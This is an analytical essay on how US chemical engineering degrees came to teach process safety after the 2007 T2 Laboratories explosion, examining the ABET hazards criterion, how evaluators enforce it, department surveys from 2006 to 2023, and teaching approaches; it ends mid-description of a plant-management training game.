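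The CSB had already asked OSHA to extend its process safety standard in 2002. The CSB's study of 167 serious reactive accidents, published that year, found that more than half involved chemicals the federal process safety rules did not cover. The recommendation was still open seven years later.

At the meeting, board member Gary Visscher asked why the new report focused on education. Hall answered that investigators kept seeing small entrepreneurial companies take up dangerous chemistry without recognizing the hazard, usually beyond the reach of regulators. The CSB had made recommendations to regulators, industry and big companies, and was looking for a way to reach the small ones. It had not yet tried universities, and it chose education partly because other remedies had failed.

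The report lists four earlier runaway accidents in which a company had failed to recognize a reactive hazard.

| Company and year | Harm | What went wrong before the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Morton International, New Jersey, 1998 | 9 injured | Two hazard reviews never considered a runaway reaction |
| Concept Sciences, Pennsylvania, 1999 | 5 killed, 6 injured | The company made its first full-sized batch without a systematic study of reactive hazards |
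| MFG Chemical, Georgia, 2004 | 154 people sent to a hospital | Laboratory tests aimed at high yield and low cost missed a second heat-producing reaction |
| Synthron, North Carolina, 2006 | 1 killed, 14 injured | Managers enlarged a recipe and more than doubled the rate of heat release |

MFG Chemical's accident was very similar to T2's. The company searched the literature for patent restrictions instead of hazards, and it scaled up from a 30-gallon reactor to a 4,000-gallon one without appreciating how much harder the bigger vessel would be to cool.

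Morton, a large manufacturer, doesn't match Hall's description of a small entrepreneurial company, but its accident may be the better argument for education. Unlike T2, Morton reviewed the hazards. It did so twice, and both times the reviewers overlooked one of the most common reactive hazards. If a HAZOP team at T2 had known as little about runaway reactions as Morton's reviewers, it might have missed the danger too.

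A rule about chemical engineering degrees also leaves out some of the people involved. The owner who developed T2's recipe and ran the laboratory tests was a chemist, and the distributor who helped him with the research had a doctorate in chemistry. *T2 Laboratories, Reactive Hazard Recognition*, a conference abstract by Hall, Nikityn and colleagues, describes the recommendations as aimed at chemists as well as chemical engineers. But chemical engineering degrees were the only ones the CSB formally asked AIChE and ABET to change. The CSB's only other recommendation was that AIChE promote the safety certificates to its student members.

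### What one accident can establish

The T2 accident is good evidence of a gap in chemical engineers' training. A man could earn a chemical engineering degree, work in industry, advise his university on its courses and design the pressure relief for a large reactor without learning to test for a runaway reaction. The investigators also explained in physical detail how this kind of ignorance can kill people.

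The T2 case can't establish that teaching process safety prevents accidents. The CSB investigates plants where something has gone wrong, so it doesn't study engineers who never took a safety course and never had an explosion, or count the accidents that happen to engineers who did take one.

Adding the four earlier accidents doesn't solve this problem. If 11 percent of engineers had taken a required course and it had no effect, the chance that all five accidents would involve engineers without the course would be 0.89 to the fifth power, or about 56 percent. It would therefore be unremarkable if none of the engineers had taken one, and the report's summaries of the other four accidents don't cover what the engineers had studied.

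The closest available comparison is Afton, the only other American producer of MCMT, which had made it since the late 1950s. The CSB found no publicly known accidents there, and Hall said that the company was fully aware of how the material behaves. Afton's engineers presumably attended universities similar to those of T2's engineers. If so, Afton made up for the gap in their degrees with its own knowledge.

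The CSB's best reply starts from the same comparison. Afton had decades of experience to pass on to a new engineer, while T2's two owners were new to reactive chemistry themselves. A company with 12 employees may have nobody who can teach the subject, and if federal rules don't cover its process, no inspector will ask for a hazard analysis. University may be the only place where its engineers can be sure of hearing about reactive hazards. The CSB can also point to its wider study of reactive accidents, which Forest's *Risk-Based Process Safety in Chemical Engineering Curriculum* cites for the finding that companies often fail to recognize and evaluate such hazards.

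A few hours of teaching is a small burden compared with four deaths and a destroyed plant. A course would therefore be justified if it occasionally led an engineer to send a sample to a laboratory before building a reactor, and the CSB does not need to show that it would certainly have saved T2. Hall's own claim was fairly modest. He said in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Finds T2 Laboratories Explosion Caused by Failure of Cooling System* (2009) that with the right education, future engineers would be able to "more fully comprehend the hazards" of chemical manufacturing.

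## What the ABET requirement says and how it is enforced

The CSB had no power over university courses, so it addressed its conclusions about T2 to two private organizations, ABET and AIChE. The CSB's *T2 Laboratories Inc. Reactive Chemical Explosion* contains three recommendations. Two of them, one to each organization, asked ABET and AIChE to work together to add "reactive hazard awareness" to the requirements for a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering. The third asked AIChE to tell all its student members about the safety certificates and encourage them to enroll.

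### From recommendation to rule

On September 22, 2009, a week after the CSB's board approved its report, Chemical Online (2009) reported that AIChE officials planned to meet ABET's representatives about the curriculum. AIChE's Education and Accreditation Committee then drafted new program criteria. *CSB Recommendations From the T2 Laboratories Inc. Investigation*, a paper for an AIChE conference, covered the changes AIChE had proposed by then.

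The wording was still going through ABET's approval process when *Process Hazards Emphasis In the New ABET Chemical Engineering Program Criteria* was presented at an AIChE conference on October 18, 2011. ABET's board approved that year's changes eleven days later. They took effect with the 2012–13 reviews, according to ABET's *Accreditation Criteria, Policy and Procedure Changes for the 2012-2013 Review Cycle*.

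ABET's documents rule out 2010 as the date of the change, though at least one later account gives it. The 2011–12 criteria include every change ABET's board had approved up to October 30, 2010, and their section on chemical engineering does not mention hazards. The 2010 date may be that of AIChE's proposal.

On April 2, 2012, CSB chairman Rafael Moure-Eraso formally commended AIChE for an "outstanding" response that exceeded what the agency had recommended (CSB, 2012). The first reviews under the new criteria had not yet taken place, so he can only have been judging the text of the rule. The announcement doesn't mention the recommendation about certificates, and enrollment in SAChE courses was still low when AIChE overhauled the program.

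### Seven words

Since the 2012–13 reviews, ABET has required chemical engineering curricula to include the application of science to the design, analysis and control of processes, "including the hazards associated with these processes." ABET has rearranged the surrounding text, but the quoted phrase is unchanged in the 2026–27 criteria.

| Reviews | What the program must show | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
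| 2011–12 | Graduates have a thorough grounding in basic science and know enough to design, analyze and control processes | No mention |
| 2012–13 | The curriculum provides the grounding in science and includes its application to the design, analysis and control of processes | The seven words |
| 2026–27 | The curriculum includes applied mathematics, chemistry and physics, and the application of these sciences to processes | The seven words |
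| Proposed for 2027–28 | The same, plus a list of core engineering topics and recent training in teaching for professors | The seven words |

In 2011–12, ABET still expected a chemical engineering program to "demonstrate that graduates have" the necessary knowledge. The 2012–13 criterion, which introduced the hazards clause, instead specified what the curriculum must contain. A department can therefore point to a syllabus to show that it covers hazards, whereas if AIChE had added the clause to the old wording, an evaluator could have asked what graduates knew about them. ABET may have seen the change as tidying up, because it already limited program criteria to curriculum topics and faculty qualifications.

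The CSB made the requirement sound much more demanding than it is. According to its 2012 announcement, the change would "require proficiency" in all chemical process hazards "among a broad range of engineering disciplines." But the criterion doesn't specify teaching hours, depth of learning or a test, so it can't guarantee proficiency. By contrast, ABET's 2011–12 criteria for architectural engineering did require programs to prepare graduates to be "proficient" in subjects such as statics and thermodynamics. The hazards clause also applies only to degrees with "chemical," "biochemical," "biomolecular" or similar words in their titles, so a mechanical engineer who joins a chemical plant may never have studied process hazards.

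The CSB asked for awareness of reactive hazards, and AIChE wrote a broader clause that also covers fires, dust explosions and toxic releases. But the clause doesn't name any of these hazards. A department could teach flammability, relief valves and the spread of toxic gas, and have its final-year students design a distillation plant. That would cover process hazards by any ordinary reading, yet its graduates might know no more about runaway reactions than T2's owner did. Most students take a course on reactors, and a professor who explains how reactors heat up could easily explain what happens when the cooling fails, but the rule doesn't require it.

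The revision that ABET released for comment in October 2025 would narrow this gap slightly. It lists seven core topics that every program would have to teach, including material and energy balances, separations, and reaction or reactor engineering, which programs can now leave out. Programs would have to apply these topics and the basic sciences to processes and their hazards, but they could still teach little about how reactors explode.

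Under the same revision, professors who teach the degree's own courses would need recent training in how to teach. This wouldn't address industry's complaint that most professors have too little industrial experience, but program criteria can. In 2011–12, for example, ABET required aerospace programs to show that teachers of upper-level courses understood current industry practice.

### What an evaluator looks for

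Under ABET's policy manual for 2026–27, each program is responsible for demonstrating clearly that it complies. What counts as a demonstration depends on the program evaluator (PEV). AIChE's *Guidelines for PEVs and Programs* (2024) offers evaluators advice.

AIChE's committee interprets the seven words as requiring students to apply science to the "analysis and control of the hazards" of a process. A lecture that merely recounted the Bhopal disaster would probably fall short. The committee also insists that hazards be part of the program's process design work, although the criterion does not explicitly require this. A department doesn't need a separate process safety course, but it must identify the courses that cover the subject. It chooses which hazards to teach and must justify its choice.

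Training students to work safely in university laboratories is different from teaching them about process hazards. The committee distinguished the two in AIChE's *Guidelines for PEVs and Programs* (2020). By 2024 it had added that teaching on process hazards "should extend beyond laboratory safety training," which suggests that some departments had been offering lab training as evidence of meeting the requirement. AIChE also surveys evaluators after each visit about how the program covered hazards. If an evaluator mentions lab training, AIChE asks how that training related to process hazards.

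As part of the check, the evaluator compares the transcripts of a sample of recent graduates with a short list of required subjects, one of which is process hazards. The committee tells evaluators that they can use course titles and catalog descriptions to decide whether the curriculum covers these subjects. The sample form in the 2020 guidelines had yes and no boxes and a single row for "process design with control and hazard assessment." On such a form, a program with a good design course and one class on hazards could get the same yes as a program with a semester of process safety.

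Evaluators can look further, for example by checking whether students considered in their final-year design report what would happen if the cooling water stopped. The committee describes examples of hazards in the design work as "helpful" but does not require them.

Its advice on the university's own laboratories is far more concrete. Evaluators tour them and may check that gas cylinders are secured, eyewash stations are maintained and reactive chemicals are stored separately. If the university doesn't correct a safety violation, the evaluator reports a shortcoming. These checks protect students and mostly concern personal safety. Judging whether a class has learned to analyze a hazard takes much more time and expertise than spotting an unchained gas cylinder.

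The committee is deliberately lenient. Under its manual of procedures, it must ensure that programs meet minimum standards "while avoiding strict, narrow interpretations," and help them prepare for visits "without undue effort." It keeps advice on how to teach chemical engineering out of the guidelines so as not to encourage a strict reading. The same committee drafted the hazards clause, and each year it reviews evaluators' findings for consistency before ABET makes its final decisions. If an evaluator applied the clause more strictly than usual, the findings would go to colleagues whose job includes preventing strict interpretations.

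A deficiency still prevents a new program from being accredited until the program has fixed the problem, required all current and future students to follow the corrected curriculum, and graduated at least one of them. Because reviews are confidential, it's hard to find out whether this has ever happened over the teaching of process hazards. AIChE even tells evaluators not to include anything in its survey that could identify a program.

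*How the ChE Education Community Is Satisfying the Institute's Program Criteria* (2022), a talk at AIChE's annual meeting, used those anonymous responses to analyze "trends and best practices" in how programs had tried to meet the part of the criteria that includes hazards. The abstract doesn't give the number of programs that failed. Good examples can't show whether the rule has forced a reluctant department to do anything, though they are useful to a department that wants to improve.

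### Safety in the general criteria

ABET's general criteria partly make up for the hazards clause, which doesn't specify what students must be able to do or require programs to assess whether they can do it. The current student outcomes include the ability to design solutions "with consideration of public health, safety, and welfare," along with cultural, environmental, economic and other factors. Programs must regularly assess how far students attain this outcome.

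However, "consideration" can mean very little. AIChE explains in its 2024 guidelines that students must consider every factor on the list, but a factor need not affect the design, and a student may record that one is irrelevant. Public safety is clearly relevant to a chemical plant, but a short paragraph about it might be enough to meet the requirement.

ABET's definition of engineering design also includes considering risks. AIChE accepts several kinds of risk, including risks to profitability, so a student who works out the effect of a fall in the product's price has considered a risk.

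Final-year design projects must also use appropriate engineering standards. AIChE's examples cover reactivity hazards, process hazard analysis and pressure relief, but also emissions and the choice of construction materials. Evaluators may check that a program uses appropriate standards but must not insist on particular ones, so reactive hazards, which the CSB had singled out, are optional here too.

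The general criteria have become stricter since the T2 report. In 2011–12, they listed health and safety among possible design constraints, introduced by "such as." Under the current wording, which evaluators first used in the 2019–20 reviews, every student must consider public health and safety. If process safety teaching improved after 2019, some of the improvement may be due to this change rather than the hazards clause.

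### A more detailed list

The Safety Centre of the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), a professional body based in Britain, offers a more detailed alternative. It asked companies what they expected graduates to know about process safety, discussed the answers with universities and wrote a list of learning outcomes. *Improve Process Safety in Undergraduate Education* (Gyenes, 2019) sets out the eleven that apply to classroom teaching. A further section covers practical work such as laboratory activities, design projects and industrial placements.

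| | ABET's hazards requirement | The Safety Centre's classroom outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The hazards of processes, with no list | Eleven outcomes on the basics of process safety, safer design and risk assessment |
| Depth | No stated level | A verb for each outcome, such as define, compare or perform |
| Practical task | Hazards in the design work, as AIChE interprets the clause | A hazard identification or risk assessment for a case study |
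| Reactive hazards | Not named | Not named, but students identify the physics, chemistry and biology of hazards |
| Status | A condition of accreditation | Guidance that universities may use or ignore |

IChemE accredits degrees too, but the Safety Centre wrote its list as guidance, separate from any accreditation decision. The list gives a professor a much better idea of what to teach. For example, students should be able to explain how process safety differs from personal safety, list ways to make a process inherently safer and describe how monitoring and maintenance keep safety barriers effective.

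The outcomes are more detailed than ABET's clause, but eight of the eleven require students only to define, describe, list or explain something. The most demanding outcome requires them to carry out a hazard identification or risk assessment themselves. The list doesn't mention runaway reactions, so a university could probably follow it closely and still teach little about the hazard that destroyed T2.

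Eight universities in several countries, all supporting members of the Safety Centre, compared the classroom outcomes with their own courses. All already taught process safety and reported that they covered every outcome in the first group, which deals with the basics. This is weak evidence that the list would work elsewhere, because the universities assessed themselves, and those that support a safety center are likely to take the subject seriously.

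Most of the universities reported that students might understand inherently safer design but still know little about safety barriers. Copyright restrictions made it hard to teach industrial codes thoroughly, and some universities had too little time for risk assessment. When the Safety Centre asked about teaching risk assessment, one university cited a required three-hour course on risk management. So even a detailed list of topics allows very shallow teaching unless somebody also checks how deeply each topic is taught.

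Participants also suggested why other universities might not teach process safety at all. Lecturers who have never worked in industry may give it a low priority, and departments may have nobody competent to teach it. A stricter rule could lead a department to give the subject a higher priority, but a department without a competent teacher would still need to find one.

### How strict should the rule be?

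One argument for a loose rule is that chemical engineering graduates work in industries with different hazards, making gasoline, medicines, food and computer chips. A detailed list of requirements written for refineries would suit some departments badly, and AIChE would have to take each correction through ABET's slow approval process.

The degree also has little room for another course, and a required three-credit course in process safety would take up a fifteenth of ABET's minimum for engineering topics. AIChE's committee doesn't require a separate course in process control either, although control has been in the criteria longer than hazards have. Teaching safety within other courses also has an advantage, because a student who learns about runaway reactions while studying reactors can see how the hazard follows from the equations.

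Those who want a stricter rule can reply that departments were already free to decide how much process safety to teach before 2011, and the survey that the CSB relied on found that few required it. The rule still leaves that decision to departments, so it depends on a willingness that few of them had shown. A minimum standard matters most in the departments that care least about the subject, and a department that teaches an hour of process safety can answer yes on the same form as one that teaches forty.

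AIChE could propose a compromise modeled on ABET's criteria for other disciplines. In 2026–27, ABET requires biomedical engineering curricula to include "experience in" taking measurements from living systems, and civil engineering curricula to include the application of principles of risk. A chemical engineering criterion could require every student to gain experience in identifying and evaluating process hazards, including reactive ones. Departments could still choose the course and the number of hours, and evaluators would have a definite task to look for in student work.

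The arguments for curricular freedom are fairly strong against compulsory hours or a compulsory course, but much weaker against naming reactive hazards in the criterion. Naming them would add only a few words to the criterion and take up little space in any curriculum, and reactive hazards were the reason the CSB asked for a rule.

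## Surveys of departments: what changed in teaching

Because ABET keeps its reviews confidential, departments' survey answers are the best record of what they did after 2011. The answers show that required courses became much more common, but they are weaker evidence of how much of the change was due to ABET.

### Required courses, 2006 to 2023

Four surveys asked departments whether every student had to take a separate process safety course. The Mary Kay O'Connor Process Safety Center at Texas A&M University ran the first two, in 2006 and 2012. The third, reported in *Hazards Associated with Chemical, Physical and/or Biological Processes in the ChE Curriculum* (Shaeiwitz and AbuBakr, 2014), questioned department chairs and ABET's program evaluators. The fourth is the 2023 survey by Ford and colleagues, who also collected the earlier results.

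| Year | Departments that answered | Departments with a required course | Share of those that answered | Share of all departments, if none of the others had one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 102 | 21 | 21% | 12% |
| 2012 | 106 | 29 | 27% | 17% |
| 2014 | 81 | 30 | 37% | 18% |
| 2023 | 95 | 42 | 44% | 25% |

The counts for the first three years are calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives minimums, based on the 180 departments that received the survey in 2006 and on a total of 166 for later years. The total of 166 is calculated from figures in *What should every graduating chemical engineer know about process safety* (Harding, Harding and Montagna), which gives the 2012 results as a share both of the departments that answered and of all programs.

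The share of responding departments that required a process safety course doubled between 2006 and 2023. Chance could explain the small rise between any two consecutive surveys, but it is unlikely to explain the rise over the whole period. If the respondents in both years had been random samples from an unchanged population, a gap that wide would occur less than 0.1% of the time.

Much of the early rise seems to have come from making existing courses compulsory. The share of responding departments that offered process safety as an elective was 24 percent in 2006, 23 percent in 2012 and 9 percent in 2014. Adding the departments that required a course gives 45, 50 and 46 percent, so the share with any process safety course barely changed. The shift to required courses still matters a great deal, because an elective mainly attracts students who are already interested.

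### Where the CSB's 11 percent came from

The 11 percent that the CSB (2009) cited in its T2 report comes from the same 2006 survey. The CSB reported that 180 departments were surveyed and that another 13 percent offered an elective. It appears to have divided the same counts, 21 and 24 departments, by all 180 that received the survey, then dropped the decimals from 11.7 and 13.3 percent. This calculation treats the 78 departments that didn't respond as if they had answered no.

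The increase is about twofold when counted the same way in both years, from 21 to 44 percent of respondents or from 12 to 25 percent of all departments. Comparing the CSB's 11 percent with the 44 percent of 2023 gives a fourfold increase because those two figures were counted differently.

Nobody knows how many of the departments that did not respond had a required course. If all of them did, the true share in 2006 was 55 percent, higher than the share among respondents in 2023. That is implausible, but it shows how much the estimated share depends on the departments that did not respond.

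The CSB's argument still holds after the correction, since a fifth of departments is a small minority. A bigger problem is that the 2006 survey left out process safety taught within other courses. A department that covered runaway reactions in its reactor course and hazards in its design project would have counted as not requiring the subject.

*Best Practices In Teaching Process Safety* (AbuBakr, Crowl and colleagues, 2012) reports the results of a December 2011 survey. Of 87 departments, 57 taught process safety in several courses and 17 in a dedicated one. ABET had approved the hazards requirement only weeks earlier, so most of this teaching must already have been in place.

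### What the 2023 survey found

Ford and colleagues ran their survey for a committee of AIChE's education division. They asked where in the degree students met process safety, how deeply students were expected to learn it, and which materials departments used. The committee advertised the survey in newsletters and on a mailing list for department heads, and its members emailed professors they knew. Just over half of the respondents taught process safety themselves.

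Forty-six percent of departments integrated process safety into several courses, 22 percent taught it in a required course, and another 22 percent did both. The rest probably used electives or activities organized through AIChE, which the questionnaire also offered as answers. In total, 74 percent taught process safety within several courses, including a few departments that combined this approach with electives or AIChE activities.

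Departments with a required course tended to be larger, with an average graduating class of about 80 students, compared with 55 in departments that relied on integrated teaching. Ford and colleagues found that at least 34 percent of the American students who graduated in 2022 came from departments with a required course, and at least 24 percent from departments with integrated teaching alone. Most of the remaining 42 percent attended departments that didn't answer the survey, some of which may also have had a required course.

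The courses also seem to have become longer. In the 2014 survey, 46 percent of the courses with a reported length carried three credits and 31 percent carried one. In 2023, 62 percent carried three and 19 percent carried one.

It is much harder to tell how much integrated teaching a student receives. Sixty-nine departments described theirs, and more than half covered process safety in the reactor course, process control, laboratories and the final design project. But the survey didn't ask about hours, so a single lecture on relief valves counts as much as a month on the hazards of a design.

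The committee's surveys of individual courses suggest that coverage can be limited. In 2022, 97 percent of responding departments covered process safety in the final design course. But in 2017, only 46 percent of unit operations laboratory courses, where students run small-scale plant equipment, had students identify safety, health and environmental issues, and only 11.5 percent directly assessed whether they could. Coverage also didn't always grow. In 2011, 64 percent of courses on material and energy balances included safety, health and environment, but in 2021 only 48 percent of first courses on the subject did.

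Each department gave the highest Bloom level it expected students to reach in each of ten process safety skills and nine risk management skills. Departments that relied on integrated teaching expected the least. They more often expected nothing for a given skill, and more of their expectations were limited to remembering and understanding. Departments with a required course expected more, and those that also taught process safety in other courses expected the most. All these departments had their highest expectations for identifying and analyzing hazards and their lowest for codes and standards.

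Expectations for managing risk were lower overall. They were highest for past accidents and personal protective equipment. Protective equipment belongs mainly to personal safety, so some departments may still be confusing personal safety with process safety, as some respondents remarked.

Ford and colleagues hadn't expected integrated teaching to do worse than a required course alone, because a department can set the same goals either way. Who filled in the form may explain part of the gap. In departments with only a required course, 19 of the 21 respondents listed themselves as process safety instructors, compared with 12 of 44 in departments that relied on integrated teaching. A professor who teaches the whole subject knows what the course requires, while someone answering for several colleagues may have to guess or leave a box blank.

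Departments also differed in how many of SAChE's 36 online courses they required.

| SAChE courses required | Share of departments |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 1–5 | 34% |
| 6–15 | 20% |
| 16 or more | 9% |

Departments that relied on integrated teaching were the most likely to require no SAChE courses, and those with only a required process safety course used them the most. *Analysis of the Use of SAChE Modules in Undergraduate Programs* compares the 19 departments that required 6 to 15 SAChE courses with the 36 that required none. On average across the process safety skills, the share of departments expecting students to apply and analyze was 9 percentage points higher in the first group. For managing risk, it was 12 points higher. The groups differed little at the top Bloom levels. The paper suggests that departments use the online courses for the basics and spend class time on harder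 work. This explanation fits the pattern, although the groups are small.

The same paper warns that if a professor lets students hand in all their certificates at the end of the semester, some will probably submit falsified ones.

### Crowded degrees and inexperienced teachers

Twenty-four respondents whose departments had no required process safety course commented that it was hard to fit the subject into the degree. Eleven mentioned limits on credits, and one wrote that the department was already under pressure to cut about 15 credits. Nine mentioned the final design course, which is already full. It is the natural place for process safety because it is where students first consider a whole plant.

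Other authors also report that degrees have little room for new material. In *Process safety in the classroom*, Dee, Cox and Ogle (2015) reviewed the published course requirements and syllabi of American universities and wrote that it is difficult to add anything to an "already overloaded curriculum". Fogler and Hirshfield (2021) offer safety modules that fit inside existing courses because most degrees have almost no free credit hours for a new course.

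A department that finds the credits still has to decide when to teach the course. Students need to know some thermodynamics, fluid flow and reactor theory before they can analyze a hazard, and they need hazard analysis before they start their final design project. That leaves little time between the two, and most departments with a required course teach it in the fourth year. One respondent whose course came in the last term found it hard to connect the course with the design project. Another, who taught third-year students, said they were still learning much of the engineering the course relied on.

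Ford and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles and university web pages to look up the careers of respondents who taught process safety, and concluded that the complaints about lack of industrial experience were justified. Instructors in departments that relied on integrated teaching were more likely to have worked in industry than those in departments with a required course, but the latter, if they had industrial experience, usually had more years of it. The integrated-teaching group contains only 12 people, all willing to call themselves process safety instructors, so they may not be typical of everyone who gives a safety lecture in such a department.

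Six respondents reported trouble staffing a required course. One said most students find the subject boring and most professors aren't eager to teach it. Crowl, who co-wrote the survey, recalled the same staffing complaints from 1990, two years before SAChE was formed. Free workshops and much better teaching material have evidently not solved the problem.

Many departments turn to industry for expertise they lack, by inviting guest speakers or having an instructor work with an industrial mentor. This gives students stories from practice but helps less with exercises, because companies are reluctant to share real examples. One respondent's biggest challenge was finding detailed drawings of an industrial plant on which students could practice a HAZOP.

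### A separate course or integrated teaching?

Professors were debating whether to teach safety in a separate course or within existing ones long before ABET's rule. *Teaching Chemical Process Safety* (Pintar, 1999) describes the advantages and drawbacks of each approach. A separate course makes students concentrate on safety and has room for topics that fit badly elsewhere, such as relief system design and the spread of toxic gas, but students may treat the material as unrelated to the rest of their engineering. Integrated teaching presents hazards in context, and its biggest difficulty is getting every professor to follow through.

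Pintar's own department, at Michigan Technological University, started a safety program in its unit operations laboratory in 1982, added an elective safety course in 1986 and made it compulsory in 1993, eighteen years before ABET approved the hazards requirement.

In *Never Give Safety a Day Off*, Carter and Davis argue that every chemical engineering course should have safety outcomes in its syllabus, so that each professor is accountable for teaching them. They consider relying on a single course the least effective approach, because students fail to connect it with their other subjects.

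The evidence comes from two departments' accounts of their own teaching, at Northeastern University and the University of Minnesota Duluth. At Northeastern, every student in the classes concerned met or exceeded the department's expectations. At Duluth, class discussions and problems solved in class worked best, and SAChE modules used on their own worked worst. Duluth had also found that teaching safety in only one or two courses did not sustain a safety culture.

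This is weak evidence against a separate course. A standard that every student meets can't distinguish good teaching from adequate teaching, and neither assessment compared integrated teaching with a well-taught required course. Both departments also put unusual effort into the change. Duluth's leadership built its program around "conservation of life," a principle it ranked alongside the conservation of mass and energy. At Northeastern, two professors experienced in process safety helped their colleagues rewrite their courses. Few of the 44 departments that relied on integrated teaching in 2023 probably did as much.

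The survey evidence for a separate course is weak too, since it measures what teachers hope for and depends on who answered. But a department can't drop a required course by accident, whereas a safety lecture inside a course on fluid flow can disappear when the professor retires or swaps courses with a colleague. At an AIChE panel on the 2023 results, summarized in *Analysis of the Use of SAChE Modules in Undergraduate Programs*, participants recommended holding summer retreats to check that everyone was covering their share and reminding professors who take over a course about its "unstated, secret learning objectives." If integrated teaching needs this much oversight, it is probably patchy in departments that don't provide it.

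The better method therefore depends on the department. Integrated teaching may well work at least as well as a separate course where most professors care about process safety. If few of them do, even a one-credit required course is the safer choice, because it appears on every transcript and somebody has to teach it. Using both methods looks best in the survey but takes the most time.

### Reactivity hazards in the reactor course

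Even a required process safety course can neglect reactive hazards. Two surveys of the course on kinetics and reactor design come closest to measuring what the CSB wanted. In 2010, 25 percent of responding departments covered reactivity hazards in this course. In 2020, 68 percent of the courses did.

Silverstein and Vigeant (2012), in *Results of the 2010 Survey on Teaching Chemical Reaction Engineering*, received answers from 60 of the 158 programs they contacted in the United States and Canada. They predicted that reactivity hazard analysis would probably become a major topic in response to ABET's new criteria. For the later survey, Ford, Brennan and colleagues (2021), in *How We Teach*, collected answers on 87 courses at 80 institutions. The first survey's percentage is a share of departments, while the later one's is a share of courses. But only a few institutions reported more than one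 course, so this difference can't explain the 43-point gap, and neither can chance.

The wording of the questions might explain the apparent improvement. In 2010, "safety and runaway reactions" was a separate topic from reactivity hazards, and 74 percent of departments covered it. *How We Teach* refers more generally to "reaction hazards." If the 2020 survey no longer separated the two topics, a professor who had always taught runaway reactions could have been counted under "safety and runaway reactions" in 2010 and under "reaction hazards" in 2020. It would then be fairer to compare the 74 percent from 2010 with the 68 percent from 2020, which would show no improvement.

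In 2009 the CSB judged coverage of reactivity hazards "limited at best." The survey taken a year later supports that judgment if reactivity hazards are counted as a separate topic, but it also shows that 74 percent of departments were already teaching the kind of reaction that destroyed T2's reactor.

Still, the two topics are different. T2's owners knew that their intended reaction could overheat, but not that a second one could follow. A professor can teach the heat balance of a runaway reaction thoroughly without asking students what other reactions the chemicals in the vessel could undergo. If the number of courses that cover these other reactions really did more than double, that is the most valuable change in any of the surveys.

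Coverage remained fairly shallow. In 2020, more than 80 percent of the courses treated the standard reactor topics in depth. More than 60 percent included reaction hazards, but in less depth. About a third left out reactivity hazards, although some of those departments may have taught them elsewhere.

### How much of the change was due to ABET?

People close to the change thought ABET's requirement was driving it. According to Dee and colleagues, the requirement compelled departments to adjust their curricula, and the conference version of their paper, *Process Safety in the Classroom* (2014), describes departments as starting the changes immediately. Carter and Davis write that several programs responded by adding a process safety course.

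The dates fit this fairly well. The share of departments with a required course rose by about one percentage point a year from 2006 to 2012, by five points a year from 2012 to 2014, when the first reviews under the new criteria took place, and by less than a point a year after that. The fall in electives, from 23 to 9 percent, fits even better. The rule covers every student's curriculum, so an elective doesn't satisfy it, and a department that had one in 2012 had an obvious reason to make it compulsory. If the samples were random, a drop that large would occur by chance only about once in a hundred times.

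But these surveys are too rough to support strong conclusions from a two-year change. The share of departments teaching process safety in several courses was 66 percent in December 2011, about half in the 2014 survey, according to Harding and colleagues, and 74 percent in 2023. The dip probably reflects differences in samples and questions rather than departments dropping the subject and then taking it up again. Those differences would have moved the result by about 15 points, which is more than the rise in required courses between 2012 and 2014.

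It is also unclear when the rise began. The increase from 21 to 27 percent between 2006 and 2012 looks like a trend that began before the first reviews. But AbuBakr and colleagues report that only 20 percent of departments had a dedicated course in December 2011, so most of that increase could have come after ABET's decision.

Departments could change their teaching before the decision. Within six months of the CSB's recommendations, *Teaching Reactive Chemical Hazards to Chemical Engineers* (Crowl, 2010) presented a webinar for departments that might not know how industry handles reactive hazards. Purdue University made a process safety course compulsory less than 24 months after it was proposed in 2010, according to *Establishing a 3 Credit Course in PSM for Undergraduate Engineers* (2013). The abstract gives "academic direction and industrial needs" as the reasons. Purdue may have been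 anticipating ABET's rule, responding to the T2 accident or listening to its alumni in industry, who helped to develop the course.

An earlier accreditation rule gives reason for caution about the effect of such rules. Pintar notes that the program criteria of the late 1990s required a working knowledge of the safety aspects of chemical processes. By 2009, the CSB found no requirement to teach process safety or reactive hazards. The older rule may have had some effect while it was in force, but about four-fifths of responding departments had no required course in process safety in 2006.

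Respondents chose whether to take part, and people who answer a survey about safety teaching probably care about it more than those who don't. In 2023, committee members wrote to professors they knew, which likely brought in more enthusiasts. Nobody can check whether the bias was similar in 2006 and 2023, but it may have been, since the response rate was a little under 60 percent in both years.

There is no American comparison group either, because nearly all the country's chemical engineering departments seek ABET accreditation. Other countries could provide one. Ford and colleagues write that process safety education has developed similarly worldwide, which suggests that part of the American rise would have happened without ABET. *Analysis of chemical engineering curriculum to improve process safety competency* (Sofri, Reddy Prasad and colleagues, 2023) examined the subjects taught at the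 top 300 universities in an international ranking and found that undergraduate degrees still didn't cover process safety sufficiently. This overall finding covers universities under many accreditation systems, so it doesn't show whether ABET's made a difference. The 2023 survey included Canadian departments, which have their own national accreditor, but Ford and colleagues don't report the Canadian results separately.

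The ABET requirement probably led some departments to make an optional course compulsory and encouraged others to add reactivity hazards to the reactor course. Pressure for such changes also came from companies, SAChE and the T2 report, so the requirement probably accounts for only part of the doubling.

A better test would compare departments by the date of their ABET review. Reviews are staggered, so some departments faced the new rule in 2012 and others several years later. If the rule was the main cause, departments with early reviews should have changed their teaching first. Ford and colleagues didn't ask departments when they had introduced their courses, when ABET had last reviewed them or why they had made the change. Asking for reasons might not settle much, because a department may have more than one. *Establishing Process Safety Culture in the Chemical Engineering Curriculum* (2026),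 which describes the program at a single institution, mentions both ABET's criteria and what industry expects as reasons for teaching the subject.

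## Classroom studies: what students learn

A process safety course can teach students facts, such as what a runaway reaction is, or a technical skill, such as carrying out a HAZOP. It may also improve their judgment when safety competes with a deadline or a manager's good opinion. Much of the research concerns judgment, the hardest of the three to measure in a classroom. Final-year students nearly always say that safety comes first, and they also favor it in a simulated plant. But the studies provide little evidence that teaching improved their judgment, and none tested students again after the course.

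### A game about running a plant

Anastasio, Bassett and colleagues point out in *Collaborative Research* that students taking a process safety test tend to choose whichever answer sounds safest, because they lose nothing by doing so. Their group, which includes Cheryl Bodnar and Daniel Burkey, therefore worked with the developer Filament Games on *Contents Under Pressure*, a browser game in which a student manages a chemical plant as a hurricane approaches.

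The story covers fifteen days, and students can play only one per calendar day, so that the game becomes part of their routine. Each day takes roughly five to fifteen minutes and requires around twenty decisions, many as trivial as assigning mop duty. Students respond to three operators, a safety supervisor, a plant manager and an adopted daughter by clicking one of two cards.

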